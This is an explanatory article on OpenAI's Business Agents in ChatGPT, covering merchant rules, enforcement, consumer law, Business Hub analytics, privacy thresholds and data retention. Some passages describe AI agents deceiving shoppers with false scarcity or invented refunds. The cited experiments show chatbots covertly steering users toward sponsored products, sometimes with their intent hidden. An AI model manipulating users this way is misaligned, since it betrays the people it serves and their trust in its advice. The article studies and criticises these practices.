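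Pressure is harder to define. "Only one pair left, and two other people are looking at it" is a pressure tactic if the shop has plenty in stock, but if only one pair is left, saying so helps a shopper who needs the shoes soon. A false countdown would surely break the rule, and so would repeatedly trying to change the mind of a shopper who has declined. It is unclear from Constantin's summary whether a shop that tells its agent to mention a genuine sale in every reply is applying pressure or just selling in the ordinary way.

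The approval rule applies to fewer actions at present because shoppers still buy on the shop's own website. If shoppers become able to buy inside the chat, an agent shouldn't treat "those look great" as an order. The rule should already stop an agent from passing on a shopper's email address just because she mentioned it. The difficult cases will probably be requests that combine several actions, such as a single button that both reserves a pair of shoes and signs her up for marketing.

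Agents must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to everyone who uses its services and took effect in their current form on 20 November. The policies ban using the services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. This helps with some cases that the word "pressure" leaves unclear. Suppose a shopper tells Fellside's agent that she is frightened of injuring her knee again. The agent could reasonably explain how two shoes differ in cushioning. But if it told her, without evidence, that she would probably be injured unless she bought the more expensive pair, it would be using her fear to make a sale.

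The usage policies also forbid stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials. A shoe shop's agent therefore can't present itself as a podiatrist, even if the shop employs one. The policies also ban promoting unhealthy dieting, unhealthy exercise or age-restricted goods to teenagers.

### Misleading listings

A shop can also mislead people by putting false information in its feed. OpenAI's commerce policies, which the company updated again on 29 September, prohibit merchants from misrepresenting a product's price, availability, origin, condition or key characteristics. They also prohibit fake reviews, fabricated endorsements, hidden fees and misleading refund terms.

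These rules are more specific than the agent rules that Constantin describes. For example, Harbour could break the rule on hidden fees by advertising $115 shoes and revealing an unavoidable charge only at the last step. Fellside could break the rule on refund terms by promising "easy returns" while accepting only unworn shoes, although whether such a vague phrase is misleading would depend on what else the shopper saw.

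The commerce policies predate Business Agents, but they forbid merchants from using "ChatGPT shopping features" deceptively. That term very likely covers an agent that helps people choose shoes, but it less clearly covers one for an online accountancy service, where the agent policy and the usage policies may matter more.

### Enforcement

OpenAI enforces all these rules itself. Its powers are broad, but it has set out no fixed scale of penalties in its general terms.

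| Rules | What they cover | What OpenAI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Business Agents policy | How agents deal with users | Remove the agent |
| Commerce policies | Product listings and merchants | Remove listings or restrict the merchant |
| Usage policies | All use of OpenAI's services | Withdraw access or impose other penalties |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated three days after the launch, allow OpenAI to remove any Business Agent at any time, for any reason and without notice. The business that made the agent can also remove it. A shop that believes OpenAI has misapplied its usage policies can appeal.

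Shoppers can report an agent from within ChatGPT. The terms describe this feature as a way to report breaches of the usage policies, which prohibit deceit and fraud. A pricing error might not be a breach, so a shopper who wants the right price should contact the shop.

The rules will be hardest to enforce when the shopper doesn't know an agent has broken them. She can easily report an insult, but if an agent tells her only one pair is left when the shop has fifty, she might never find out, and the shop has no incentive to tell her. OpenAI runs the system and would be better placed to compare an agent's claims with the shop's feed. It doesn't appear to have published whether or how often it checks Business Agents this way.

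### A seller inside an adviser's app

People often ask ChatGPT for advice because it doesn't work for a particular shop. A Business Agent does, and OpenAI lets that shop set the agent's guidelines, so even an honest agent has a conflict of interest.

Suppose Fellside makes $60 on one pair of running shoes and $20 on another that would suit most beginners equally well. It could tell its agent to suggest the first pair whenever both fit the shopper's needs. The agent could follow that instruction while disclosing that it is an AI, quoting correct prices and applying no pressure. None of the four reported requirements clearly forbids this, and the shopper could not see the instruction.

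A chat can also be more persuasive than a product page because the shopper explains what matters to her. If she mentions an old injury, a tight budget and a race in three weeks, the agent can tailor its pitch to those details. Good shop assistants do the same, and it often helps the customer. But a seller can also use the same details to find the argument she is least likely to resist.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total of 2,012 people, on how much this kind of persuasion affects choices. Participants chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored".

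About 61% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them to, compared with about 22% when sponsored books were given placement in ordinary search results. Random picks would be sponsored about 20% of the time, so search placement seems to have had little effect, while the chatbot's persuasion had a large one. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, differences in quality can't easily explain the gap.

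Marking books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Most participants did not notice that it was steering them, and fewer than 10% did when the researchers instructed the model to hide its intention.

In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2025) gave 179 participants a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads worked into its replies, or one with labelled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive, and trusted it less. This suggests that disclosure can change what people think of a chatbot. The book experiments are better evidence on whether disclosure changes what people choose, and in those experiments it made no clear difference.

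Neither study tested OpenAI's Business Agents. Participants in both studies used what looked like a general assistant, whereas a shopper opens a Business Agent from a particular shop's profile, so she has good reason to expect Fellside's agent to recommend Fellside's shoes. Choosing a free or cheap book also matters less to most people than spending $125, so they might think harder about the shoes. The effect of a labelled shop agent is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the book experiments, but nobody seems to have measured it.

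### The case for a labelled shop assistant

Defenders of these agents can reasonably reply that shops have always employed people to sell things. Customers know that a shoe shop assistant wants them to buy shoes there. They still ask for help, because the assistant can check the stockroom and knows whether a model runs small. Few people would feel deceived if the assistant didn't recommend a rival shop.

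A Business Agent could be useful in the same way, and it may have some advantages over a human assistant. It earns no commission and doesn't get impatient with repeated questions about returns. A shopper who feels uncomfortable can close the chat without making an excuse.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to advice. Shoppers in a store can see who employs the staff. In ChatGPT, the agent appears in the same app that has just compared several sellers for them, and perhaps helped with their work or health that morning. They may extend some of their trust in ChatGPT to the agent, even after reading the label. Scale also matters, because one pushy salesperson can mislead a few dozen customers a day, while a bad line in an agent's guidelines affects everyone who asks the relevant question.

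OpenAI's *Ad policies* require ads to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT and prohibit them from imitating its appearance or voice in a way that could make users think the ads are part of the product. Business Agents need to be just as distinguishable, but this is harder to achieve because they appear in a chat that OpenAI itself provides.

The label seems good enough for questions of fact. A shopper can ask Harbour's agent how much delivery costs without worrying much about bias towards the business, because she can check the answer. If she asks which shoes to buy, she would do better to treat the reply as a sales recommendation and ask someone else too.

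### When an agent gets it wrong: Moffatt v. Air Canada

If Harbour's agent promises a refund that Harbour then refuses, the shopper will want to know whether the promise is binding. A Canadian tribunal considered a very similar question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the discount after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, applied within the 90 days and supplied a screenshot of the chat, but Air Canada refused to pay.

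Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their loss. Air Canada pointed out that he could have followed the link and found the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

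The same reasoning would make it difficult for Harbour to deny responsibility for its agent's false promise. Harbour chose to publish the agent, supplied its information and stood to gain from the sale. For a customer who had relied on the promise, it would make little difference whether the error came from an old returns page or from the model.

But the case is only a guide, because American courts don't have to follow a decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada's chatbot was also on the airline's own website, while Harbour's agent runs inside ChatGPT on OpenAI's system. Harbour could therefore try to blame OpenAI, and a court would have to consider the role of a third party, which Moffatt's dispute didn't involve.

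The most practical lesson for a shopper from Moffatt's screenshot is to keep a copy of any answer that affects an expensive purchase. OpenAI says that businesses can't see users' chats, so Harbour may have no record of what its agent promised the shopper.

### Deceptive practices and the FTC

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, generally treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive.

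False claims about stock, prices or refunds could easily meet that test. If Harbour's agent told thousands of shoppers they could return worn sale shoes, and Harbour then refused the refunds, Harbour couldn't defend itself just by showing that a language model wrote the promise. A single wrong reply is much less likely to interest the FTC, which has limited staff and usually pursues wider patterns.

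An individual shopper can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. She may be able to use her state's consumer protection law, or file a small claims case for the money she lost. For a dispute over a $115 pair of shoes, she should probably start by asking the shop or her card company for a refund.

Owens and Law, who work at the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative, argue for more accountability in their opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. They argue that enforcers can already apply several laws to AI shopping agents, including bans on abusive and unfair practices and laws that require companies to disclose endorsements. They note that human agents make mistakes too, but have to answer for them professionally and legally.

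Endorsement rules are most useful when advice looks independent but somebody has paid for it. A properly labelled Business Agent already discloses its most obvious connection, the business it represents. The ban on deception is likely to matter more than endorsement rules for what the agent tells the shopper.

### State laws on chatbots

Several states have gone further and made rules specifically for chatbots. Most of these rules deal with whether customers know they are talking to a machine.

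| State | Main rule for a shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| California | A business may not hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive someone into a purchase |
| Maine | A business must clearly notify consumers if a chatbot could make them think they are dealing with a person |
| Utah | A business must disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks |

An agent that follows OpenAI's AI rule and is clearly labeled should have little trouble complying with these laws. The laws also strengthen the rule somewhat, because a state can act against a business that OpenAI has overlooked. Utah can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation.

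Utah law also addresses the argument that Air Canada tried. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. This doesn't make every mistaken reply illegal.

California has a new rule to help shoppers who can't get a sensible answer from a chatbot, a problem that disclosure laws don't address. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It isn't yet clear how this will work for a Business Agent inside ChatGPT, which may answer questions before a sale as well as complaints after one. A shop with Californian customers would be sensible to give its agent a phone number or email address for its staff.

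### What OpenAI's terms leave to others

OpenAI has tried to limit its responsibility for Business Agents. Its service terms treat an agent as something another user created, which may include content OpenAI doesn't control, unless OpenAI identifies itself as the builder. OpenAI also advises people in the terms to use only agents they "know and trust". This advice is awkward for a programme meant to introduce people to shops they haven't used before. The blue check isn't a guarantee of an agent's answers.

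The terms also offer beta services "as-is", without a promise that they will be free of errors. Businesses in ChatGPT is in beta, so this appears to cover Business Agents. If an agent connects to an outside service, for example to change an order, OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions they take through that connection.

Businesses also have to accept the Businesses in ChatGPT Terms. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* index lists these separately from the Business Agents policy, so a company needs to read both before it publishes an agent. The rules for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, suggest how OpenAI prefers to assign responsibility. Builders are "solely responsible" to OpenAI for what they put into a GPT and for the output based on it. That clause doesn't name Business Agents, but merchants have already had to make a similar promise about the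 accuracy of their product feeds.

These documents mainly set terms between OpenAI and the people who accept them. They can't stop the FTC from investigating either company, and OpenAI limits its disclaimer to what the law allows. They also don't give Harbour an excuse to refuse a refund its agent promised.

OpenAI's own liability to a shopper is much less certain. The company might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. That argument looks stronger if the agent repeated a false price from Harbour's feed than if the feed was right and OpenAI's model invented a discount, because Harbour didn't provide the invented discount.

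## What a business can and cannot see of shoppers' chats

OpenAI gives businesses totals but doesn't show them shoppers' conversations. Harbour, the fictional shoe shop, might learn that ChatGPT referred to its website several hundred times last month, but not who was asking or what they typed.

### What OpenAI has promised

In its launch announcement, quoted in *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026), OpenAI offered businesses the "number of mentions and website clicks" they receive and discovery topics, defined as "common themes across conversations where their website is cited". OpenAI said this would help businesses understand how ChatGPT represents them and improve the information they provide.

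According to *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026), an article on the public relations news site Everything-PR, OpenAI's promise not to share users' chats with businesses covers both ordinary ChatGPT conversations and chats with Business Agents.

The insights businesses get are about customers as a group, but the wording on OpenAI's sign-up page is looser. The phrase "explore customer insights" could make a shop owner think the insights are about particular customers.

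*ChatGPT「Business Hub」、日本の会社に今できること* (日高, 2026), a guide for Japanese companies, describes some further limits from OpenAI's help article as it stood on 24 November. The business must have passed the Persona identity check to see the insights, which cover the past 28 days. Business Hub doesn't show them until activity reaches a threshold, so a blank doesn't necessarily mean there was no activity.

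Shoppers get a much shorter explanation. When Juozas Kaziukėnas tried Chewy's agent, he saw a notice that began, "Business can't see your chats or your personal info". According to Schwartz, who published his notes, the notice went on to say that businesses get "just overall usage trends to help improve their AI agent."

"Can't see" sounds stronger than "doesn't share" because it suggests that Chewy has no way to open the chats, while "doesn't share" only describes what OpenAI does with them. In practice, a shop depends on OpenAI either way, because OpenAI handles the chats on its own system and the shop sees only what Business Hub displays.

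### Ordinary conversations and agent chats

A shopper may care much more about one of these two promises than the other. Suppose she tells ChatGPT that she had foot surgery in the spring, has $140 to spend and wants to run a half marathon. ChatGPT suggests a shop called Harbour. She opens Harbour's agent and asks only whether the shop has a certain shoe in a wide fitting.

Under the first promise, Harbour may see its total mentions rise by one, but it does not receive the conversation in which she told ChatGPT about her surgery and her budget. This promise matters to everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who have never heard of Business Agents, because ChatGPT can refer to a shop's website in almost any conversation.

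The second promise covers her question about the wide fitting. According to OpenAI, Harbour can't read what shoppers type to its agent. This is the more surprising of the two promises, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own website can usually read the transcripts, and many shoppers would assume that Harbour can too.

| Where the shopper types | Can the shop read it? | What the shop may see instead |
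|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ChatGPT conversation | No | Mentions, website clicks and discovery topics |
| A chat with the shop's agent | No | Overall trends in how people use the agent |

The notice also covers "personal info", such as a name or an email address. OpenAI requires an agent to get a user's explicit approval before it shares personal data, which implies that some sharing is possible if the user agrees. Together, the notice and this rule probably mean that a shop gets no personal information just because someone chats with its agent. Shoppers have little reason to give an agent any for now, since 日高 reports that agents could not take bookings or confirm orders in late November.

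Because agent chats are private, a shop can't read them to find the agent's mistakes. If Harbour's agent tells 30 people that they can return sale shoes, and the policy excludes sale shoes, Harbour will probably first learn of the mistake when a customer complains. Staff can test the agent, but this only catches mistakes in answers to questions they think of asking.

The public evidence for both promises comes mostly from OpenAI, and what outsiders have seen of Business Hub is consistent with it. Rijo reported that Kaziukėnas found no prompts or user data in the version he examined before launch. This is reassuring about the screen a business sees, but his examination was not an audit of the system behind it.

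### What Business Hub counts

Business Hub divides its figures into two tabs, Brand insights and Agent insights, according to Everything-PR. The Brand insights tab shows mentions, profile views, website clicks, a chart of mentions over time, and the top five discovery topics. Everything-PR describes seven-day and 28-day views, but 日高 mentions only 28-day totals.

| Figure | What it appears to count | What it doesn't show |
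|---|---|---|
| Mentions | References to an online business's website in ChatGPT's answers | The question behind each answer |
| Profile views | Times people open the business's profile | Who opened it |
| Website clicks | Clicks on links to the business's website | Whether the person arrived or bought anything |
| Discovery topics | Common themes in conversations that cite the website | The conversations themselves |
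| Agent usage trends | Overall use of the business's agent | Any individual chat |

Sources disagree most about mentions. Before the launch, Kaziukėnas described the count as the number of times a business appeared in ChatGPT's responses, and Everything-PR similarly describes it as how often ChatGPT named the business. But according to 日高, OpenAI's help article defines mentions more narrowly for online businesses, counting references to the business's website but not the brand name alone. Semrush, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, gives the same rule in *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*.

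The help article is the better guide because it gives OpenAI's own definition and describes the product after launch. Suppose ChatGPT writes, "Fellside and Harbour both sell good shoes for wide feet", and cites only Harbour's website. Under the narrower definition, only Harbour gets a mention, even though the shopper has read both names. ChatGPT could name Fellside often and Fellside could still have a low count.

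The rule can also work in a shop's favour. If ChatGPT cited Harbour's guide to measuring your feet in an answer that recommended another shop's shoes, that would apparently count as a mention of Harbour. A shop owner who reads "690 mentions" as "ChatGPT recommended us 690 times" could therefore be badly wrong.

Marketers disagreed about this kind of definition before Business Hub existed. In July 2025 Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, proposed that AI companies give website owners a tool that reports how often answers reference or quote their content. Rijo pointed out that this differs from a business appearing in an answer. OpenAI's rule for online businesses seems closer to Gabe's measure, even though it uses the word "mention".

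OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained whether a shop is counted once or several times when one answer cites three of its pages, or when a long conversation cites it in five separate answers. The published rule also covers online businesses specifically, so a restaurant's mentions may not work the same way.

Clicks are simpler, but the number of clicks can differ from the number of visits. A person might click a link and close the page before it loads, which adds a click without a visit. Someone else might read about Harbour in ChatGPT and type Harbour's address into a browser two days later, and that visit wouldn't add a click.

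A profile view is presumably counted each time someone opens the profile, so one person opening it four times might count as four views. OpenAI promises only "overall usage trends" for agents, which could mean anything from a simple count of chats to a breakdown of popular questions. A shop should check its Agent insights tab before planning around either.

### The figures of 690 mentions and 24 clicks

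The most specific numbers in the coverage of Business Hub are 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. They come from the caption to the main image of Rijo's launch report. The arithmetic is easy:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 690 mentions ÷ 28 days | About 25 mentions a day |
| 24 clicks ÷ 28 days | A little under one click a day |
| 24 clicks ÷ 690 mentions | About 3.5 clicks per 100 mentions |
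| 690 mentions ÷ 24 clicks | About 29 mentions for each click |

It is unclear whether these figures belong to a real business. The caption doesn't name an account, and OpenAI published a sample dashboard with its announcement. Everything-PR reported that the first live dashboards, shared on 10 November, had much lower click rates than the sample. In either case, 690 and 24 would be a poor target for another shop. If they come from the sample, most shops should expect fewer than 3.5 clicks per 100 mentions, and if they come from a live dashboard, they describe only one unnamed business.

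Older figures give a rough comparison. In December 2025 Vincent Terrasi described a confidential report of a kind OpenAI made available to a small group of publishers. According to Rijo's account, one large publisher's most successful page appeared in 185,000 distinct conversations in a month and received 3,800 clicks, or about two clicks per 100 conversations. At that rate, 690 appearances would bring about 14 clicks.

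But the two rates may not measure the same thing. The publisher's figure counted each conversation once. If Business Hub counts every reference, and the 690 mentions came from 460 conversations, the rate would be 5.2 clicks per 100 conversations instead of 3.5 per 100 mentions. People also click for different reasons. A reader may be satisfied with ChatGPT's summary of a news article, but someone who wants shoes has to go to a shop.

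Small numbers of clicks also vary a lot by chance. If people click independently and nothing else changes, a shop that averages 24 clicks per 28 days would get between 19 and 29 in about two-thirds of periods. An owner who sees clicks rise from 24 to 28 after rewriting the shop's product pages therefore has almost no evidence about whether the new pages work.

### Why marketers want the prompts

Business Hub doesn't show businesses what people typed, who they were or how rivals are doing. Kaziukėnas noted all three omissions before the launch and argued that the charts therefore can't show why mentions or clicks rise or fall.

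The complaint is fair. Suppose Harbour's mentions drop from 690 to 500. Fewer people may be asking about running shoes because it is December. ChatGPT may have started citing Fellside instead, or it may still name Harbour but take its facts from a review site. Harbour should respond differently to each cause, but it can't tell from the total which one is responsible.

A business cannot see its rivals' figures, so even a rise in its own mentions is hard to interpret. If Harbour's mentions rise by 10% while Fellside's double, Harbour's chart goes up even though it is falling behind. Neely (2026), in *Business representation inside ChatGPT*, called the insights "aggregated and thin" and accepted this as a fair reason for a business to wait. He still thought owners should claim their profiles, because correcting the details costs almost nothing and a wrong description can be expensive.

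Discovery topics are OpenAI's partial answer. If Harbour sees that many of the conversations citing its website are about wide fittings, it can improve its page on wide fittings without reading anybody's chat. But the topics come only from conversations that already cite Harbour, so they leave out the questions for which ChatGPT never cites it. A marketer would probably most like to know about those questions.

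Businesses can fill some of the gap with outside tracking tools, which repeatedly send ChatGPT a prepared list of questions and record which companies appear in the answers. The questions are the marketer's guesses, so they may not match what shoppers ask. Kaziukėnas suggested using the tracker to see which questions bring up the business, and Business Hub to see whether real mentions and clicks are moving in the same direction as the tracker's results.

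The main argument against releasing prompts is that people can be identified from their own words. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for things in her town and for people with her surname.

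People often reveal more in conversations with ChatGPT than in searches. A prompt might mention a shopper's operation, her budget, her town and the date of her race. Removing her name would do little to hide her identity from Harbour if only one of its customers matched the other details.

Marketers can point out that Google's Search Console shows website owners many of the searches that led people to their sites, leaving out rare ones to protect privacy. OpenAI could likewise show prompts that many people have typed, but nearly all prompts would be too rare to include. Thousands of people search for "wide running shoes", while very few type exactly the same three sentences to a chatbot. Grouping prompts into themes is a reasonable way around this, although OpenAI could surely show more than five themes.

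### How a threshold hides small groups

An aggregation threshold is the minimum a figure must reach before a business can see it. The idea is that a total based on many people reveals little about any one of them. OpenAI uses thresholds in Business Hub but hasn't published their values, as Everything-PR notes.

Suppose, for example, that the minimum is 50 conversations. In one month, 80 conversations citing Harbour's website are about wide fittings, and 12 are about shoes to wear after foot surgery.

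| Theme (invented figures) | Conversations | With a minimum of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide fittings | 80 | Harbour sees the theme |
| Shoes after foot surgery | 12 | Harbour doesn't see the theme |

This protects the 12 people with the more sensitive question. It also means that a blank doesn't mean zero, so Harbour might wrongly conclude that nobody asks about surgery. Small shops will run into this most often. A shop with 30 relevant conversations a month might see no themes at all.

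OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained whether the threshold counts conversations or people. If it counts conversations, a business could see a theme that came entirely from one anxious customer who started 50 conversations about the same operation. Counting each person once would prevent this.

### How two totals can reveal one person

A threshold applies to each total separately, but someone can learn more by comparing two totals that overlap, which privacy researchers call a differencing attack. The seven-day and 28-day views that Everything-PR describes might allow one, because the 28 days include the seven.

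Imagine that Business Hub showed Harbour the number of agent chats on each theme. Harbour published its agent four weeks ago. For the first three weeks it told only one customer, Anna, who had offered to try it. A week ago it announced the agent to everyone. The dashboard now gives these invented figures for chats about foot surgery:

| Period | Chats about foot surgery |
|---|---|
| Last 28 days | 61 |
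| Last seven days | 60 |
| The 21 days before that, by subtraction | 1 |

Both totals are above 50, so they meet the threshold for display. But they differ by one chat, which took place when Harbour believes only Anna was using the agent. Harbour therefore has good reason to think Anna asked about foot surgery, even though it never saw her messages.

The attack needs some luck and some outside knowledge. If strangers had also found the agent early, Harbour couldn't be sure the chat was Anna's. Harbour would also need to see a number beside each theme, which the published descriptions of Business Hub don't mention. The same subtraction with totals for mentions or clicks would reveal much less, perhaps only that ChatGPT had cited Harbour's website to somebody in a particular week.

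A shop could also add chats of its own. If a theme needed at least 50 chats to appear, Harbour's staff could hold 49 chats with the agent about foot surgery. If the theme then appeared, at least one other person must have raised it. OpenAI could stop the simplest version of this by ignoring chats from the accounts that manage the profile, but staff could use their personal accounts instead.

### Rounding, noise and fixed periods

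Rounding is the simplest defence. If Business Hub rounded to the nearest ten, both of Harbour's totals would appear as 60, and subtracting one from the other would give zero, which would hide Anna's chat.

A determined shop could get around this too. Harbour's staff could start new chats about foot surgery one at a time and watch the dashboard. The 28-day figure would jump to 70 after the fourth chat, when the true total reached 65, and the seven-day figure would jump after the fifth. Harbour could work out that the original totals were 61 for the 28 days and 60 for the seven, as long as no real customer asked about surgery in the meantime.

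Random noise is harder to get around. The system adds or subtracts a small random amount before displaying each total, so 61 might appear as 58 and 60 as 63. The difference is now minus five, and Harbour can't learn anything useful about Anna from it. The system has to keep the same noise for the same figure. If it picked a new random amount every time someone refreshed the page, Harbour could refresh 1,000 times and average the results to estimate the real total.

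Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It compares two versions of the data, one with a given person's information and one without. No result may be more than *e*^ε times as likely under one version as under the other, where *e* is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 1.1, so any result Harbour sees would have been nearly as likely if Anna had never used the agent.

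A smaller ε means more noise. A common method for a simple count, where each person can change the total by at most one, adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or ten when ε is 0.1. Strong privacy therefore reduces accuracy least for the biggest businesses, since an error of ten would hardly matter to a shop with 690 mentions but would make a total of 24 clicks nearly useless. If one person could add several mentions or clicks, the system would need still more noise, or a limit on each person's contribution.

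Fixed periods avoid the overlap. Business Hub could publish one total for October and another for November, and never change either. The two months have no days in common, so subtracting one total from the other wouldn't isolate any shopper. But a shop would have to wait until the end of the month to find out whether a new product page had helped. A view of the past seven or 28 days is more convenient, but if the window moves forward every day, each new total overlaps heavily with the one before.

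OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether Business Hub uses any of these defences. It may well use some, since they are standard techniques and companies often keep security details private. The case of Harbour and Anna is invented, so it isn't evidence that anyone has done this to a real shopper.

### Whether totals are private enough

People who worry about privacy can reasonably object that calling data "aggregated" doesn't guarantee privacy. An aggregate can be a total of 50 or 50,000, and a shopper can't tell from the notice in an agent chat which kind the shop will see. The risk is greatest when shoppers ask small businesses unusual questions, because the owner may know many of the customers by name.

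Totals are still far safer than transcripts. To learn one fact about Anna, Harbour needed overlapping figures, a count for each theme and three weeks in which it could be fairly sure that nobody else was using the agent. An employee could learn the same fact by reading a transcript. Most shops have neither the time nor any reason to attempt the subtraction, and a shop that did would usually learn something trivial, such as the fact that somebody asked about delivery on a Tuesday.

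That reply is convincing for a shoe shop, but less so for an online service that deals with debt, divorce or illness, where the fact that a particular person asked anything could be sensitive. OpenAI could answer much of the objection by publishing its minimum and saying whether it counts people or conversations. This would also help marketers. If a shop knew the minimum was 50, it could read a blank as "fewer than 50".

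## What OpenAI keeps and what reaches a business by other routes

OpenAI runs Business Agents on its own system, so it handles all the messages that shops can't see. A shopper might want to know how long OpenAI keeps those messages, what else it does with them, and what a shop learns about her once she leaves the chat and visits its website.

The notice in Chewy's agent chat doesn't cover either question. In notes that Schwartz published, Juozas Kaziukėnas summarized it as meaning that business chats "will remain private". That means private from the business, but a shopper could easily think it means nobody keeps the conversation.

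### OpenAI's general rules for chats

The 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use what people type for running ChatGPT, training its models and looking for fraud and misuse. It doesn't mention Business Agents, which OpenAI launched almost six months later.

A newer version of the privacy policy took effect on 10 September. *OpenAI privacy policy*, an automated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists changes to the wording on advertising data and the removal of references to two other products, Sora and Atlas. ConductAtlas last captured the policy on 21 October, so OpenAI may have added something about agents since then.

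OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained which rules cover agent chats. A shopper who types to Harbour's agent is using ChatGPT as a consumer, so the ordinary rules may apply. But the agent is also a service that OpenAI provides to Harbour, and the May policy excludes content that OpenAI processes "on behalf of customers of our business offerings", which separate agreements cover.

The table gives the rules for ordinary ChatGPT conversations on a personal account. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published rules for agent chats on any of these points.

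| What OpenAI may do with an ordinary chat | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|
| Keep it in her history | Delete it, or use Temporary Chat |
| Train models on it | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Check it for fraud and misuse | The policy lists no setting for this |
| Use it for memory | Turn off Memory, or use Temporary Chat |
| Use it to choose later ads | Turn off "Past chats and memory" in the ad controls |

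### Storage and deletion

OpenAI keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. A Temporary Chat doesn't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI deletes it automatically within 30 days.

Both rules have exceptions. OpenAI can keep material for longer to deal with fraud, security problems or legal demands. In May 2025, for example, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve, on a large scale, chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September, and people who had deleted their conversations could not use any setting to override it.

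If an agent chat appears in a shopper's history, OpenAI has stored it. OpenAI may still have a copy of an agent chat that is missing from the history, just as it temporarily keeps other chats that never appear there. A shopper may want to save any promise about refunds before deleting the chat.

### Training and review

On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI can train its models on eligible conversations. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

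Someone who doesn't want her chats used for training should change the setting before she starts typing, because OpenAI says that deleting a conversation doesn't remove material already de-identified and separated from her account for training.

Review is harder to avoid because the May policy allows OpenAI to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. OpenAI promises privacy safeguards and "clear review processes" in its usage policies, but its general statements don't specify when an employee or contractor might read a Business Agent chat. It is also unclear how much of a conversation OpenAI receives when a shopper reports an agent.

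Some review of conversations by OpenAI would probably help shoppers, because only OpenAI could notice an agent inventing refunds in hundreds of them. But someone at OpenAI might then read a message the shopper thought was private. OpenAI could reduce that risk by having a person look only when software has found a likely error.

### Memory and later advertisements

Memory lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation to another. If it covered agent chats, a shopper could tell Harbour's agent that she needs a wide fitting, and ChatGPT could take this into account a month later when she asked about hiking boots. Many people would find that convenient, but it would be less welcome if she had been buying a present for someone else or had mentioned her foot surgery.

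Turning Memory off and deleting a conversation are separate steps. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a detail may have to delete both the chat and any saved memory that contains it.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* stated in October that only Free and Go users might see ads, and that OpenAI didn't show ads to users it identified as under 18. If a user turns on personalisation, OpenAI may choose ads using their past chats, memories and previous interactions with ads.

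A shopper can turn off "Past chats and memory" while leaving other personalisation on, or turn off "Personalize ads" altogether. Even then, her current conversation can influence the ads she sees. If she deletes her ads data, OpenAI stops using it for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. Free users can remove ads by accepting lower usage limits.

The help page doesn't mention Business Agents, so it leaves open whether asking Harbour's agent about wide shoes could lead to ads for them the next day. OpenAI could target ads this way and still keep its promise not to share the chat. If Fellside paid to advertise wide shoes, OpenAI could use the shopper's question to decide to show her the ad, without showing Fellside anything she had typed.

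In some ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which people use through work or university, authorised administrators can obtain records of conversations. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether Business Agents are available in those workspaces or whether such records would include agent chats. The notice that a business can't see the chat applies to the shop and doesn't rule out access by the user's employer.

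### What the agent may know about the shopper

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what information an agent receives when a chat opens. The agent might start with only the shop's information, or OpenAI might also give it the shopper's earlier conversation, ChatGPT memories or account details. OpenAI keeps the agent chat separate from ChatGPT's own answers, but it could still copy the shopper's information into that chat at the start.

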